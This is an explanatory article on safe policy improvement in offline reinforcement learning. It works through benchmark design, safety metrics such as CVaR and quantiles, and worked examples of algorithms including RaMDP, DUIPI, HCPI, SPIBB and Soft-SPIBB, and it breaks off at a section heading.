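# How safe policy improvement algorithms perform in benchmarks on small discrete decision problems

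## What safe policy improvement promises and how a benchmark tests it

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to choose. Someone already runs a working policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and has a fixed record of what happened under it. They want a better policy but cannot test candidates on the real system. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where judging a treatment may take years. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, have in mind industrial controllers, such as those of gas turbines. The algorithm learns a new policy from the record alone, and that policy should, with high probability,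 be no worse than the current one.

Since 2019, researchers have compared algorithms for this task on problems small enough to solve exactly: a 5×5 gridworld, randomly generated problems with 50 states, and a river task called Wet Chicken. Some of the algorithms lower the estimated value of actions that appear rarely in the data, and others limit how far the new policy can differ from the old one.

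### A small example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, rewards, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. A discrete MDP has finitely many states and actions.

Suppose a robot carries a parcel from a door to a shelf. At the door it has two actions. The hallway takes two steps and always ends at the shelf. The shortcut takes one step and is equally likely to end at the shelf or at the bottom of a stairwell. Reaching the shelf gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The episode ends at the shelf or in the stairwell, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

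The return of a policy, written ρ, is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward that arrives t steps after the first step is multiplied by γ^t. A robot that always takes the hallway has a return of 0.9, because its reward comes one step after the first, while one that always takes the short cut has a return of 0.5. Always taking the hallway is therefore the optimal policy, and the optimal return ρ* is 0.9.

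Suppose the robot's existing policy takes the hallway nine times in ten and the short cut once in ten. This is the baseline policy, which the learner must not do worse than. Its return ρ_b is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

Suppose we record each step of ten trips by the baseline, nine by the hallway and one by the short cut, and the short cut happens to work. The count N(s,a) is the number of times the baseline took action a in state s in this record, so N(door, hallway) is 9 and N(door, short cut) is 1. The estimated model is the MDP whose transition probabilities are the observed frequencies and whose rewards are the observed averages. In this model, the short cut reaches the shelf with probability 1, but the true probability is 1/2.

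Basic RL, the usual point of comparison, solves the estimated model as if it were true. Here it values the short cut at 1 and the hallway at 0.9, so it always takes the short cut, and its true return is 0.5. Even a correct implementation makes this error whenever the short cut appears at least once in the ten trips and succeeds every time, which has probability 0.95¹⁰ − 0.9¹⁰, or 25%. This figure assumes that Basic RL avoids actions that never appear in the data. Laroche and colleagues ensured this by giving unseen actions the lowest possible starting value; when they tried the highest one instead, Basic RL performed very badly. With 100 trips, the probability of choosing the short cut falls to about 0.7%, if ties go to the hallway.

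The trouble is worse in larger problems because they have more rarely tried actions to be wrong about. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) recall a theorem that Basic RL's policy is close to optimal, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the smallest count of any state-action pair in the dataset. They note that the theorem helps little because this count is almost always zero, even on very small tasks.

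### The promise

In symbols, safe policy improvement requires that

P( ρ(π) ≥ ρ_b − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where π is the learned policy and both returns are returns in the true MDP. In words, with probability at least 1−δ the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's. The tolerance ζ is an amount of return and δ is a probability. Setting δ to 0.05, for instance, allows the new policy to land below ρ_b − ζ in one case out of twenty.

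An algorithm that returns the baseline unchanged keeps this promise with ζ and δ both zero, so a test has to measure improvement as well as safety. Petrik and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding the best policy that keeps the promise is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently as the problem grows. The algorithms in the benchmarks instead look for a good policy in the estimated model and add some form of caution about low counts.

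The probability in the guarantee can range over possible MDPs or possible datasets. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, in which the dataset is fixed and the true MDP is uncertain. In the theorem that Scholl and colleagues prove for their own algorithm, the MDP is fixed and the dataset is random, since the baseline could have produced a more or less favorable one by chance. A benchmark is closer to the second version because it draws many datasets and counts the outcomes.

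Because of the tolerance ζ, a policy can fall short in two senses, and the literature uses "safe" for the absence of either. A baseline shortfall is a run in which the learned policy is worse than the baseline. A bound violation is a run in which it falls below the level the theorem guarantees, ρ_b − ζ. With ζ = 0.1, the guaranteed level for the parcel robot is 0.76. A policy that takes the hallway 80% of the time has a return of 0.82, which is a baseline shortfall but not a bound violation. A policy that picks each route half the time has a return of 0.70, which is both. The two levels can be far apart. In one Wet Chicken test by Scholl and colleagues, the baseline's return was 29.5 and the guaranteed level was 21.5.

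On random problems with a very good baseline, Laroche and colleagues describe their algorithms as the only safe ones, and in the next sentence defend a loss against the baseline as predicted by the theory. The two statements are consistent if "safe" means "within the tolerance". An operator who wanted no loss at all would not call the same result safe. A single run that violates the bound would not refute the theorem, because the theorem permits violations in a share δ of cases.

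### The test

The benchmarks all follow roughly the procedure that Laroche and colleagues set out in 2019:

1. Fix a true MDP and a baseline policy. For the random problems, generate a new pair in every run.
2. Let the baseline act in the true MDP until the dataset has the required size. In the gridworld the sizes run from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, a trajectory being one episode from start to finish.
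3. Give the dataset to each algorithm, usually along with the baseline policy, and let it compute a new policy. The algorithm never sees the true MDP.
4. Compute the new policy's return in the true MDP and record it.
5. Repeat with a fresh dataset.

Scholl and colleagues repeated the loop 10,000 times, Laroche and colleagues 100,000 times, and Simão and colleagues 250,000 times. This many runs are necessary because the failures of interest are rare. An algorithm that fails in one run out of a thousand will fail about ten times in 10,000 runs, but most likely not at all in 300.

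Step 4 computes the policy's value exactly, without trial runs. The value of each state under a policy is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. When the transition probabilities are known, this gives one linear equation per state, and a computer solves 25 or 50 such equations almost instantly. Any spread in the scores therefore comes from the datasets and, in the random problems, also from the changing MDPs and baselines.

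Exact evaluation is possible only because the experimenter built the MDP and kept it small. On a real system nobody knows the true transition probabilities, and if they did, they would not need to learn from a record. Even in simulation, exact evaluation is lost once the states are continuous. Several of the same papers include a helicopter navigation task of this kind, where the experimenters have to run each learned policy in simulation and average the results. Laroche and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 steps, and the measurements were still noisy enough that the baseline's worst scores fell below its mean, although the baseline never changes. In Simão and colleagues' version, the baseline scored above its own average in 49.9% of evaluations. A learned policy that scores slightly below the baseline on this task may therefore be no worse than it, whereas on the small discrete problems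 a lower score means the policy is worse.

### Normalised scores

Returns from different random problems are not comparable, since one MDP may have an optimal return of 0.7 and another of 0.5. The random benchmarks therefore use normalised performance:

(ρ − ρ_b) / (ρ* − ρ_b)

The baseline scores 0, the optimal policy scores 1, and a policy that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. The parcel robot that always takes the short cut scores (0.5 − 0.86) / (0.9 − 0.86) = −9.

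That −9 is so low partly because the baseline was already good, leaving a denominator of only 0.04. The benchmarks measure how good a baseline is by its baseline quality η, which places its return between that of the uniformly random policy (η = 0) and the optimum (η = 1). The robot's baseline has η = 0.8, as random choice between the two routes gives 0.7. By these definitions, the uniformly random policy always scores −η/(1−η), which is −0.11 at η = 0.1 and −9 at η = 0.9. The same loss of return relative to the baseline, on the same problem, gives a score nine times as far below zero at η = 0.9 as at η = 0.1. A score of −0.5 against an η = 0.9 baseline is a loss of only 5% of the distance between random and optimal behaviour. The size of a negative score is therefore hard to compare across baselines, but a negative score always means that the policy is worse than its baseline.

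### What the worst 1% of runs reveals

The papers summarise the scores from thousands of runs using the mean and the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall), which is the average score of the lowest-scoring 1% of runs. With 100,000 runs, the 1%-CVaR averages 1,000 scores, and with 10,000 runs it averages 100. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, also look at the worst 0.1%.

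A 1%-CVaR curve gives only limited information about how often an algorithm fails. If the 1%-CVaR is at or above the baseline, fewer than 1% of runs fell short of the baseline, because otherwise every score in the worst 1% would be below it, and so would their average. If the 1%-CVaR is below the baseline, at least one run fell short, but the curve doesn't show how many. A few runs may have done very badly, or every run may have fallen slightly short. The red cells in the heat maps of the 2019 papers, which mark combinations of settings where the CVaR is below the baseline, likewise don't show how many runs fell short.

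In an invented example, method A scores −6 in 0.1% of runs and +0.5 in the rest. A tenth of its worst 1% of runs therefore score −6 and the other nine tenths score +0.5, so its 1%-CVaR is 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.15. Method B scores −0.1 in 5% of runs and +0.5 in the rest. Its worst 1% of runs all score −0.1, so its 1%-CVaR is −0.1. Method A has the worse CVaR even though it falls short one-fiftieth as often as method B.

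The CVaR ranks B higher, which is correct if a single bad policy could wreck the turbine, but wrong here if the question is how often the new policy is worse than the old one. The table also includes Basic RL on the parcel problem, and it reports the 1%-quantile, which is the score at the edge of the worst 1%.

| Method | Runs below the baseline | Mean | 1%-quantile | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
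| A | 0.1% | +0.49 | +0.5 | −0.15 |
| B | 5% | +0.47 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Basic RL, 10 trips | 25% | −1.5 | −9 | −9 |
| Basic RL, 100 trips | 0.7% | +0.93 | +1 | −6.0 |

As the number of trips increases from 10 to 100, the share of runs in which Basic RL fails drops from a quarter to less than one in a hundred. But its 1%-CVaR only rises from −9 to −6, so on a plot of that measure the method would still look thoroughly unreliable.

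Simão and colleagues plot the 1%-quantile where the earlier papers plot the CVaR, and point out the difference in a footnote. A quantile below zero means that at least 1% of runs fell short, and one at or above zero means that at most 1% did. The quantile does not measure how far those runs fell short, so it would not change if method A's disasters scored −60. It is also never lower than the CVaR of the same runs, so a curve from their paper will tend to look safer than one from the others even when the algorithm behaves identically.

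The simplest way to measure safety is to report the share of runs that beat the baseline. Simão and colleagues do this for the helicopter problem, with 1,000 datasets per method. On datasets of 10,000 transitions, RaMDP, a penalising method, averaged 3.16, while SPIBB, a restricting method that used a neural network's estimate of the baseline, averaged 2.97. But RaMDP beat the true baseline in only 87.6% of runs, compared with 97.3% for SPIBB. For the random discrete problems, the paper reports only the mean and the 1%-quantile, although exact evaluation would make the share of successful runs more reliable there.

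## The algorithms compared, worked through on one decision

Most of the algorithms in the benchmarks build on policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP. Policy iteration alternates between two steps until the policy stops changing. The evaluation step computes Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The improvement step shifts the policy in every state towards the actions with the highest Q. Basic RL runs this procedure on the estimated model with no further precautions.

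Scholl and colleagues sort the more cautious algorithms by the step in which they account for uncertainty. Penalising methods do so in the evaluation step, by lowering the Q of actions that appear rarely in the data, and then choose the best action as usual. Restricting methods leave the estimates unchanged and, in the improvement step, limit how far the new policy may move from the baseline where data are scarce. The same division appears in the earlier conference version, *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which also added two penalising methods, R-MIN and DUIPI, that were missing from the 2019 comparisons.

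A penalising method can run on the dataset alone, but a restricting method also needs the baseline's action probabilities. An operator may not have these if the dataset records only which actions were taken, not how likely each one was. Simão and colleagues' 2019 paper covers that case.

### One state, four actions

Laroche and colleagues illustrate two of their algorithms on a single state with four actions, two of them poorly sampled. The table gives each action's estimated value and baseline probability, with sample counts added so that the other algorithms can run on the same example.

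| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Baseline probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Count | 4 | 100 | 100 | 4 |

In this example, each episode consists of one action and one reward, which keeps the arithmetic short. The estimated value of an action is then the average of its recorded rewards. All rewards lie between −10 and 10, and each action's rewards have a standard deviation of 4. The baseline's estimated return is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.6.

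This baseline would take action 4 about 42 times in 208 decisions, but the action appears only 4 times in the data, so a different policy must have collected them. Of the rules below, this affects only HCPI, which needs that policy's action probabilities.

Basic RL puts all the probability on action 4. Its estimated value comes from four rewards, so the standard error is 4/√4 = 2. For action 3, with a hundred rewards, the standard error is 0.4. Action 4 looks best but could easily be worse than action 3, and every other algorithm has to handle that uncertainty.

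### Penalising methods

RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP) comes from work by Petrik and colleagues in 2016. It subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward and then solves the model as Basic RL would:

R̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − κ/√N(s,a)

Here R̂ is the average observed reward and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses a square root because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. It reduces the reward for action 4 to 4 − κ/2 and the reward for action 3 to 3 − κ/10, which are equal at κ = 2.5. RaMDP always takes action 4 below that value, as Basic RL does, and always takes action 3 above it. It can mix the two actions only at the tie.

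In the original theory, a formula fixes the penalty, so κ can't be adjusted. Laroche and colleagues put that penalty at about 100/√N for their problems, in which no policy can earn a return above 1. An action would need a count of 10,000 before the penalty fell to 1. They therefore made κ a tunable parameter, and later papers have done the same.

In problems with many steps, RaMDP subtracts the penalty at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy that only takes actions with a count of 100 can lose up to 20 × κ/10 = 2κ of its return, even though each action is fairly well sampled.

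R-MIN is simpler. Scholl and colleagues made it by inverting R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2003. R-MAX gives rarely tried actions the best possible value so that the learner will go and try them. R-MIN gives them the worst:

Q(s,a) = R_min/(1−γ) if N(s,a) ≤ N∧

where R_min is the lowest possible reward, and R_min/(1−γ) is the return from receiving it for ever. Actions with higher counts keep their ordinary values. Scholl and colleagues apply the rule in every round of evaluation and not just at the end, so that the low value also spreads to actions that are likely to lead to a poorly sampled one.

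In the one-step example, the worst value is −10. With N∧ from 4 to 99, actions 1 and 4 drop to −10 and R-MIN takes action 3. With N∧ = 3, action 4 keeps its value of 4 and R-MIN takes action 4 instead. With N∧ = 100, all four actions drop to −10, so R-MIN ranks them equally.

DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration) estimates how uncertain each Q actually is, where RaMDP and R-MIN look only at counts. Schneegass and colleagues proposed it in 2010. The adjusted value is

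Q_u(s,a) = Q(s,a) − ξ √Var Q(s,a)

so ξ is the number of standard deviations to subtract. The variance comes from the usual rule for propagating errors: multiply the variance of each uncertain input by the square of the output's sensitivity to it, and add up. The inputs to Q(s,a) are the estimated transition probabilities P̂, the estimated rewards R̂, and the Q-values of the next states. Applied to the evaluation step, the rule gives

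Var Q(s,a) ≈ Σ_s′ [γ P̂(s′|s,a)]² Σ_a′ π(a′|s′)² Var Q(s′,a′)
 + Σ_s′ [R̂(s,a,s′) + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)]² Var P̂(s′|s,a)
 + Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a)² Var R̂(s,a,s′)

The first line propagates the uncertainty about later values, and the other two add the uncertainty about the action's next state and reward. DUIPI updates Q and its variance together in each iteration. "Diagonal" means it ignores correlations between the errors of different state-action pairs. Schneegass and colleagues also had a much slower version with the full covariances. The correlations mattered on a problem with 6 states and 2 actions but not on one with 18 states and 4 actions. Scholl and colleagues use the diagonal version because all their problems are larger than that.

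In the one-step example only the last line remains, and the standard deviation of each Q is the standard error of its average reward (ignoring the Bayesian prior that DUIPI uses for its estimates). Action 4 gets 4 − 2ξ and action 3 gets 3 − 0.4ξ, so action 3 has the higher value once ξ exceeds 0.625. Because the rewards of both actions have the same standard deviation here, DUIPI ranks the actions as RaMDP does with κ = 4ξ. If the rewards of action 4 had a standard deviation of 1, its standard error would be 0.5, and action 3 would have the higher value only once ξ exceeded 10. RaMDP's penalty would be the same in both cases. DUIPI's penalty also grows more slowly over a sequence of steps, because the variances of independent errors add. Over ten equally uncertain steps without discounting, the total penalty is ten times the single-step penalty under RaMDP and about 3.2 times under DUIPI.

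If the errors are normal, the true value exceeds Q_u with probability F(ξ), where F is the standard normal distribution function. For ξ = 1, this is 84%. This interpretation depends on the variance being about right. Unlike the other penalising methods, DUIPI uses an improvement step that is not greedy and can leave probability on several actions. Scholl and colleagues found that the original version sometimes chose actions that never occur in the data. They added a check that sets the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible, which strongly improved the results. All their reported DUIPI results include this check.

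Robust MDP, which dates from 2005, replaces the single estimated model with a set Ξ of plausible models and maximises the return in the worst of them:

maximise over π the minimum over M in Ξ of ρ(π, M)

A model is in the set if, for every state and action, its transition probabilities differ from the estimated ones by at most e(s,a) in total, and its reward differs from the estimate by at most e(s,a) × R_max, where R_max is the largest possible absolute reward. The error function is

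e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the accepted probability of error. With one state, four actions and δ = 0.1, this is 3.19/√N. Multiplied by R_max = 10, it puts the worst plausible reward of action 3 at 3 − 3.2 = −0.2. For action 4 the formula gives 4 − 15.9, which is below the lowest possible reward, so its worst plausible reward is −10. Robust MDP takes action 3. On a one-step decision it is in effect RaMDP with κ at 31.9, a value set by theory, when 2.5 would have been enough to abandon action 4. By the criterion of Scholl and colleagues it belongs with the penalising methods, though they leave it out of their experiments because it had done poorly in 2019.

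In longer problems, the plausible models can also differ in where actions lead. The total difference between two probability distributions is at most 2. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, e(s,a) falls below 2 only once an action has a count of at least 13. Until then, the set includes all possible transition probabilities, and in the worst model the action can lead to whichever state is worst.

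### HCPI, which tests candidates on held-out data

High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015, fits neither group well. It builds a handful of finished policies and then tests them on data that it kept back. In the version that Laroche and colleagues implemented, one part of the dataset goes to an ordinary learning algorithm, which produces a policy π_t. The candidates are mixtures of this policy with the baseline,

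(1 − α) π_t + α π_b, for α = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1

and HCPI returns the candidate with the highest lower bound on its return in the rest of the data.

The held-out data come from a different policy, so HCPI reweights them, a technique called importance sampling. It multiplies the return of each trajectory by the ratio of the candidate's probability of choosing those actions to the probability under the policy that collected the data. The weighted returns are correct on average. Their mean X̄ and standard deviation σ over n trajectories give the bound

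X̄ − (σ/√n) t

where t is the (1−δ)-quantile of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Thomas and colleagues had offered two other bounds as well. Laroche and colleagues judged one too conservative and the other too slow to compute.

Suppose the example's record splits evenly, leaving 104 decisions for the test: 2 of action 1, 50 each of actions 2 and 3, and 2 of action 4. The learned policy always takes action 4, so its evaluation gives the 2 decisions with that action a weight of 52 each and the other 102 a weight of zero. Even if every reward equalled its action's average, the estimate would be 4 with a standard error of 2.8, and the 95% lower bound would be −0.7. The baseline's estimate is 2.6 and its lower bound is 1.7. The mixtures fall in between, so HCPI returns the baseline unchanged.

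The weights cause more trouble over many steps because they multiply. A candidate that is twice as likely as the data-collecting policy to take each of ten recorded actions gives that trajectory a weight of 1,024. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guo and colleagues that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the problem. The advantage of importance sampling is that it does not depend on an estimated model.

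### SPIBB

SPIBB stands for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. It begins by listing the state-action pairs whose count is below the threshold N∧. Laroche and colleagues call this list the bootstrapped set. (Scholl and colleagues also include pairs whose count equals the threshold.) The main algorithm, Π_b-SPIBB, requires

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) for every pair in the bootstrapped set

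The improvement step keeps the baseline's probabilities for the listed actions and gives all the remaining probability in that state to the best unlisted action. If N∧ is 10, for example, actions 1 and 4 keep their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The other 0.7, which the baseline divides between actions 2 and 3, all goes to action 3. The new policy is (0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2), with an estimated return of 3.0.

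The weakness is that Π_b-SPIBB must go on taking action 1 a tenth of the time, although that action has the lowest estimate of all. The variant Π≤b-SPIBB changes the equality into an inequality:

π(a|s) ≤ π_b(a|s) for every pair in the bootstrapped set

Π_≤b-SPIBB may take a poorly sampled action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. The improvement step goes through the actions from the highest estimate to the lowest. Each poorly sampled action receives its baseline probability, or whatever probability is left if that is less, and the first well-sampled action receives the rest. Here action 4 gets 0.2 and action 3 gets the remaining 0.8, for a policy of (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) and an estimated return of 3.2. The safety theorem covers Π_b-SPIBB but not this variant.

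Both algorithms keep the baseline's probabilities in a state where every action is below the threshold. If exactly one action is well sampled, Π_b-SPIBB still keeps them, because it can only give that action its own probability back. Π≤b-SPIBB can move probability to that action from poorly sampled actions that look worse. With N∧ = 0, no action counts as poorly sampled, and both algorithms become Basic RL.

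SPIBB does not correct the estimated value of action 4. That estimate still affects the value of this state, and therefore the values of earlier actions that lead here, but its weight is at most 0.2, compared with 1 under Basic RL.

### Soft-SPIBB

A threshold treats an action with a count of 9 and one with a count of 0 identically, and an action with a count of 11 as fully known. Nadjahi and colleagues replace it with a budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

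Σ_a e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Changing an action's probability uses up budget in proportion to the action's error, e(s,a). The policy can therefore change a lot on well-sampled actions or a little on poorly sampled ones. Π_b-SPIBB is the special case where the error is infinite for actions in the bootstrapped set and ε/2 for all others. The policy then cannot change the probabilities of bootstrapped actions. It can freely redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions, because the absolute changes in a state never add up to more than 2 and so never use more than the budget of ε.

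Nadjahi and colleagues use two error functions, each a constant divided by √N. The first is the e(s,a) of Robust MDP, which bounds the error in the transition probabilities. The second bounds the error in the baseline's Q-values and lacks the factor 2^|S| inside the logarithm. With 50 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the constants are 9.3 and 4.2, so the second function allows about 2.2 times as much change for the same ε.

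For the example, take e = 1/√N and ε = 0.1. The errors are 0.5 for actions 1 and 4 and 0.1 for actions 2 and 3. Moving probability from one action to another costs the sum of their errors for each unit moved:

- From action 2 to action 3, a unit costs 0.2 and raises the estimated return by 1, a gain of 5 per unit of budget.
- From action 1 to action 3, or from action 2 to action 4, it costs 0.6 and gains 2, which is 3.3 per unit of budget.
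- From action 1 to action 4, it costs 1 and gains 3.
- From action 3 to action 4, it costs 0.6 and gains 1, or 1.7 per unit of budget.

The best solution starts with the first of these and moves all 0.4 from action 2 to action 3, which uses 0.08. The remaining 0.02 allows a move of 0.033 from action 1 to action 3. The result is (0.067, 0, 0.733, 0.2), with an estimated return of 3.07. Exact-Soft-SPIBB finds this solution by linear programming. The absolute values in the constraint are not linear, so the algorithm adds one auxiliary variable per action, which must be at least as large as both the increase and the decrease in that action's probability.

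As ε grows, the exact solution passes through several of the earlier algorithms' answers:

| Budget ε | Exact-Soft-SPIBB policy | Same as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | baseline |
| 0.04 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2) | |
| 0.08 | (0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2) | Π_b-SPIBB |
| 0.10 | (0.067, 0, 0.733, 0.2) | |
| 0.14 | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) | Π≤b-SPIBB |
| 0.34 | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.7) | |
| 0.52 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Basic RL |

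Soft-SPIBB moves gradually towards action 4, whereas RaMDP jumps from one action to the other at κ = 2.5. This gradual change holds in general, but the coincidences are due to these particular numbers.

Solving a linear program for every state in every round is slow, so Nadjahi and colleagues also give an approximate version, Approx-Soft-SPIBB. It takes probability away from the action with the lowest Q, call it a⁻, and gives it to the action a with the largest

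(Q(s,a) − Q(s,a⁻)) / e(s,a)

It then subtracts the amount used from the budget and moves on to the next-worst action, until the budget runs out or only the best action remains. In the example it starts with action 1. The ratios are 10 for action 2, 20 for action 3 and 6 for action 4, so action 3 receives action 1's probability. If each transfer uses the amount the constraint specifies, moving all 0.1 uses 0.06 of the budget. Action 2 is next. Action 3 again has the best ratio, and the remaining 0.04 is enough to move 0.2 to it. The resulting policy is (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2), with an estimated return of 3.0.

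That is less than the exact version's 3.07, although both use the same budget. The ratio accounts for the error of the action that gains probability but not the error of the action that loses it. The approximate version therefore uses more than half its budget on removing action 1, which takes a lot of budget because the action is poorly sampled. It then has too little left to finish moving probability from action 2 to action 3, which takes less budget per unit of probability.

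In the timing test by Nadjahi and colleagues, Approx-Soft-SPIBB took about twice as long as Basic RL and less time than Π_b-SPIBB. Because an approximate step can make a policy worse, the algorithm could cycle forever between two policies. To prevent this, it keeps the old action probabilities in each state unless the new ones are at least as good under the current Q. Nadjahi and colleagues also tested "1-step" versions of both algorithms, which stop after a single improvement step.

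### Two later versions of Soft-SPIBB

The proof that Nadjahi and colleagues gave for the full version of Soft-SPIBB has a flaw, which Scholl and colleagues repaired by changing the algorithm. Their Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB keeps the budget and adds a second condition in every state:

Σ_a Q̂_b(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σ_a Q̂_b(s,a) π_b(a|s)

Here Q̂_b(s,a) is the average return observed after the baseline took action a in state s. The new policy has to choose actions that were at least as good on average as the baseline's choices, assuming the baseline is followed afterwards.

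A one-step problem has no later decisions, so every transfer goes from a lower average to a higher one. The condition therefore never blocks one, and the answer is again (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The condition starts to matter when there are later decisions. Suppose one door leads to a room where the baseline earns 1 but the new policy would earn 5, and another door always gives 3. Soft-SPIBB moves probability to the first door because 5 is more than 3. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB compares 1 with 3 and does not allow this move unless improvements elsewhere in the same state make up for it. It therefore misses some improvements that require changing several decisions together.

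Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB makes the opposite change. It relaxes the budget in the same way that Π≤b-SPIBB relaxes Π_b-SPIBB, by counting only increases:

Σ_a e(s,a) max{0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)} ≤ ε

Only increases in an action's probability now count toward the limit ε, which is 0.1 here. Moving all the probability of actions 1 and 2 to action 3 uses 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of that limit. Action 3 is then the worst action left, so the algorithm uses the other 0.05 to move 0.1 of its probability to action 4, at 0.5 per unit of probability. The resulting policy is (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3), with an estimated return of 3.3. It raises action 4 above its baseline probability, which Π≤b-SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would never do. The algorithm is a heuristic with no safety proof.

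### When the estimates are wrong

Estimated return is highest for the algorithm that relies most on the estimates, so it can't show which policy is safe. The next table adds two cases in which the true values of the poorly sampled actions differ from their estimates. In one, the four trials of action 4 were lucky and its true value is 0. In the other, actions 1 and 4 both have a true value of 5. No estimate is off by more than two standard errors in either case. The settings are κ above 2.5 for RaMDP, N∧ = 10 for R-MIN and SPIBB, and ε = 0.1 for the Soft-SPIBB family.

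| Method | Policy | Estimated return | True return, action 4 worth 0 | True return, actions 1 and 4 worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, HCPI | (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Basic RL | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| RaMDP, R-MIN, Robust MDP | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | (0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
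| Exact-Soft-SPIBB | (0.067, 0, 0.733, 0.2) | 3.07 | 2.27 | 3.53 |
| Approx- and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

When action 4 is bad, the penalising methods do best, because they have dropped it while the restricting methods still take it at least a fifth of the time. When the poorly sampled actions are better than they look, the penalising methods end up below the baseline, because a penalty protects against overestimating the new policy but not against underestimating the old one. The penalising methods chose the action with the most dependable return, 3.0, while the baseline earned 3.2 from a mixture that included the poorly sampled actions.

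Π_b-SPIBB gains exactly 0.4 in both cases. It takes actions 1 and 4 as often as the baseline does, so its gain depends only on the well-measured difference between actions 2 and 3. The other restricting methods are less protected against errors in the estimates for actions 1 and 4. Π≤b-SPIBB would do worse than the baseline if the true value of action 1 were above 7, and Approx-Soft-SPIBB would if it were above 5. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which raised the probability of action 4, would do worse if that action's true value were below −3 and the other estimates were right.

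The groups differ more in states that the data hardly cover. If all four actions had a count of 2, RaMDP would subtract the same amount from each and take action 4, as Basic RL does. R-MIN would rate all four equally bad, and the SPIBB algorithms would return the baseline. Such states are common when the baseline collects the data, because the data then include few visits to the states it tends to avoid.

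### Why the comparisons leave out baseline regret

An objective that Petrik and colleagues proposed in 2016 deals directly with the underestimated baseline. Instead of maximising the worst-case return, it maximises the worst-case improvement over the baseline:

maximise over π the minimum over M in Ξ of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)]

Both policies are evaluated in the same model, so an action that both take equally often does not lower the new policy's worst-case improvement. The one-step decision can be solved by hand. The worst-case improvement is the estimated improvement minus a penalty of Σ_a |π(a) − π_b(a)| e(a) R_max, and this penalty is R_max times the sum that Soft-SPIBB keeps within its budget. If e(a) R_max is written as κ/√N(a), as in RaMDP, and κ = 4, the only transfer of probability that increases the worst-case improvement is from action 2 to action 3. Each unit of probability moved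 adds 1 to the estimated improvement and 0.8 to the penalty. The solution is (0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2), the same as Π_b-SPIBB's. RaMDP with the same κ would always take action 3. At the theoretical κ of 31.9, no transfer increases the worst-case improvement, so the solution is the baseline.

Over many steps, the calculation can no longer be done one state at a time, because changing the model in one state affects the returns of both policies to different degrees. Since the general problem is NP-hard, Petrik and colleagues proposed an approximation called ARBRM (approximate robust baseline regret minimization). Laroche and colleagues give three reasons for leaving it out of their benchmarks. ARBRM assumes that the transition probabilities of the baseline's actions contain no error. It takes so much computation that measuring its safety over many runs is hard on all but simple tasks. Its guarantee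 also depends on a conservative safety test, which consistently failed in their experiments.

The third reason would not have been enough on its own. Robust MDP and RaMDP come with a similar test, which also failed every time, and Laroche and colleagues ran both without it. The assumption about transition probabilities is a better reason. The baselines they used give every action some probability in every state, so assuming no error in the baseline's transitions means assuming no error in any transition. ARBRM would then treat the estimated model as exact and produce the same results as Basic RL.

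RaMDP's formula does not contain the baseline policy, so it does not distinguish an action that the baseline relies on from one that it never takes. Including RaMDP in the benchmarks therefore does not mean that they cover baseline regret, even though Scholl and colleagues present it as the approximation that Petrik and colleagues derived for the NP-hard problem.

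## The 5×5 gridworld: SPIBB against four competitors

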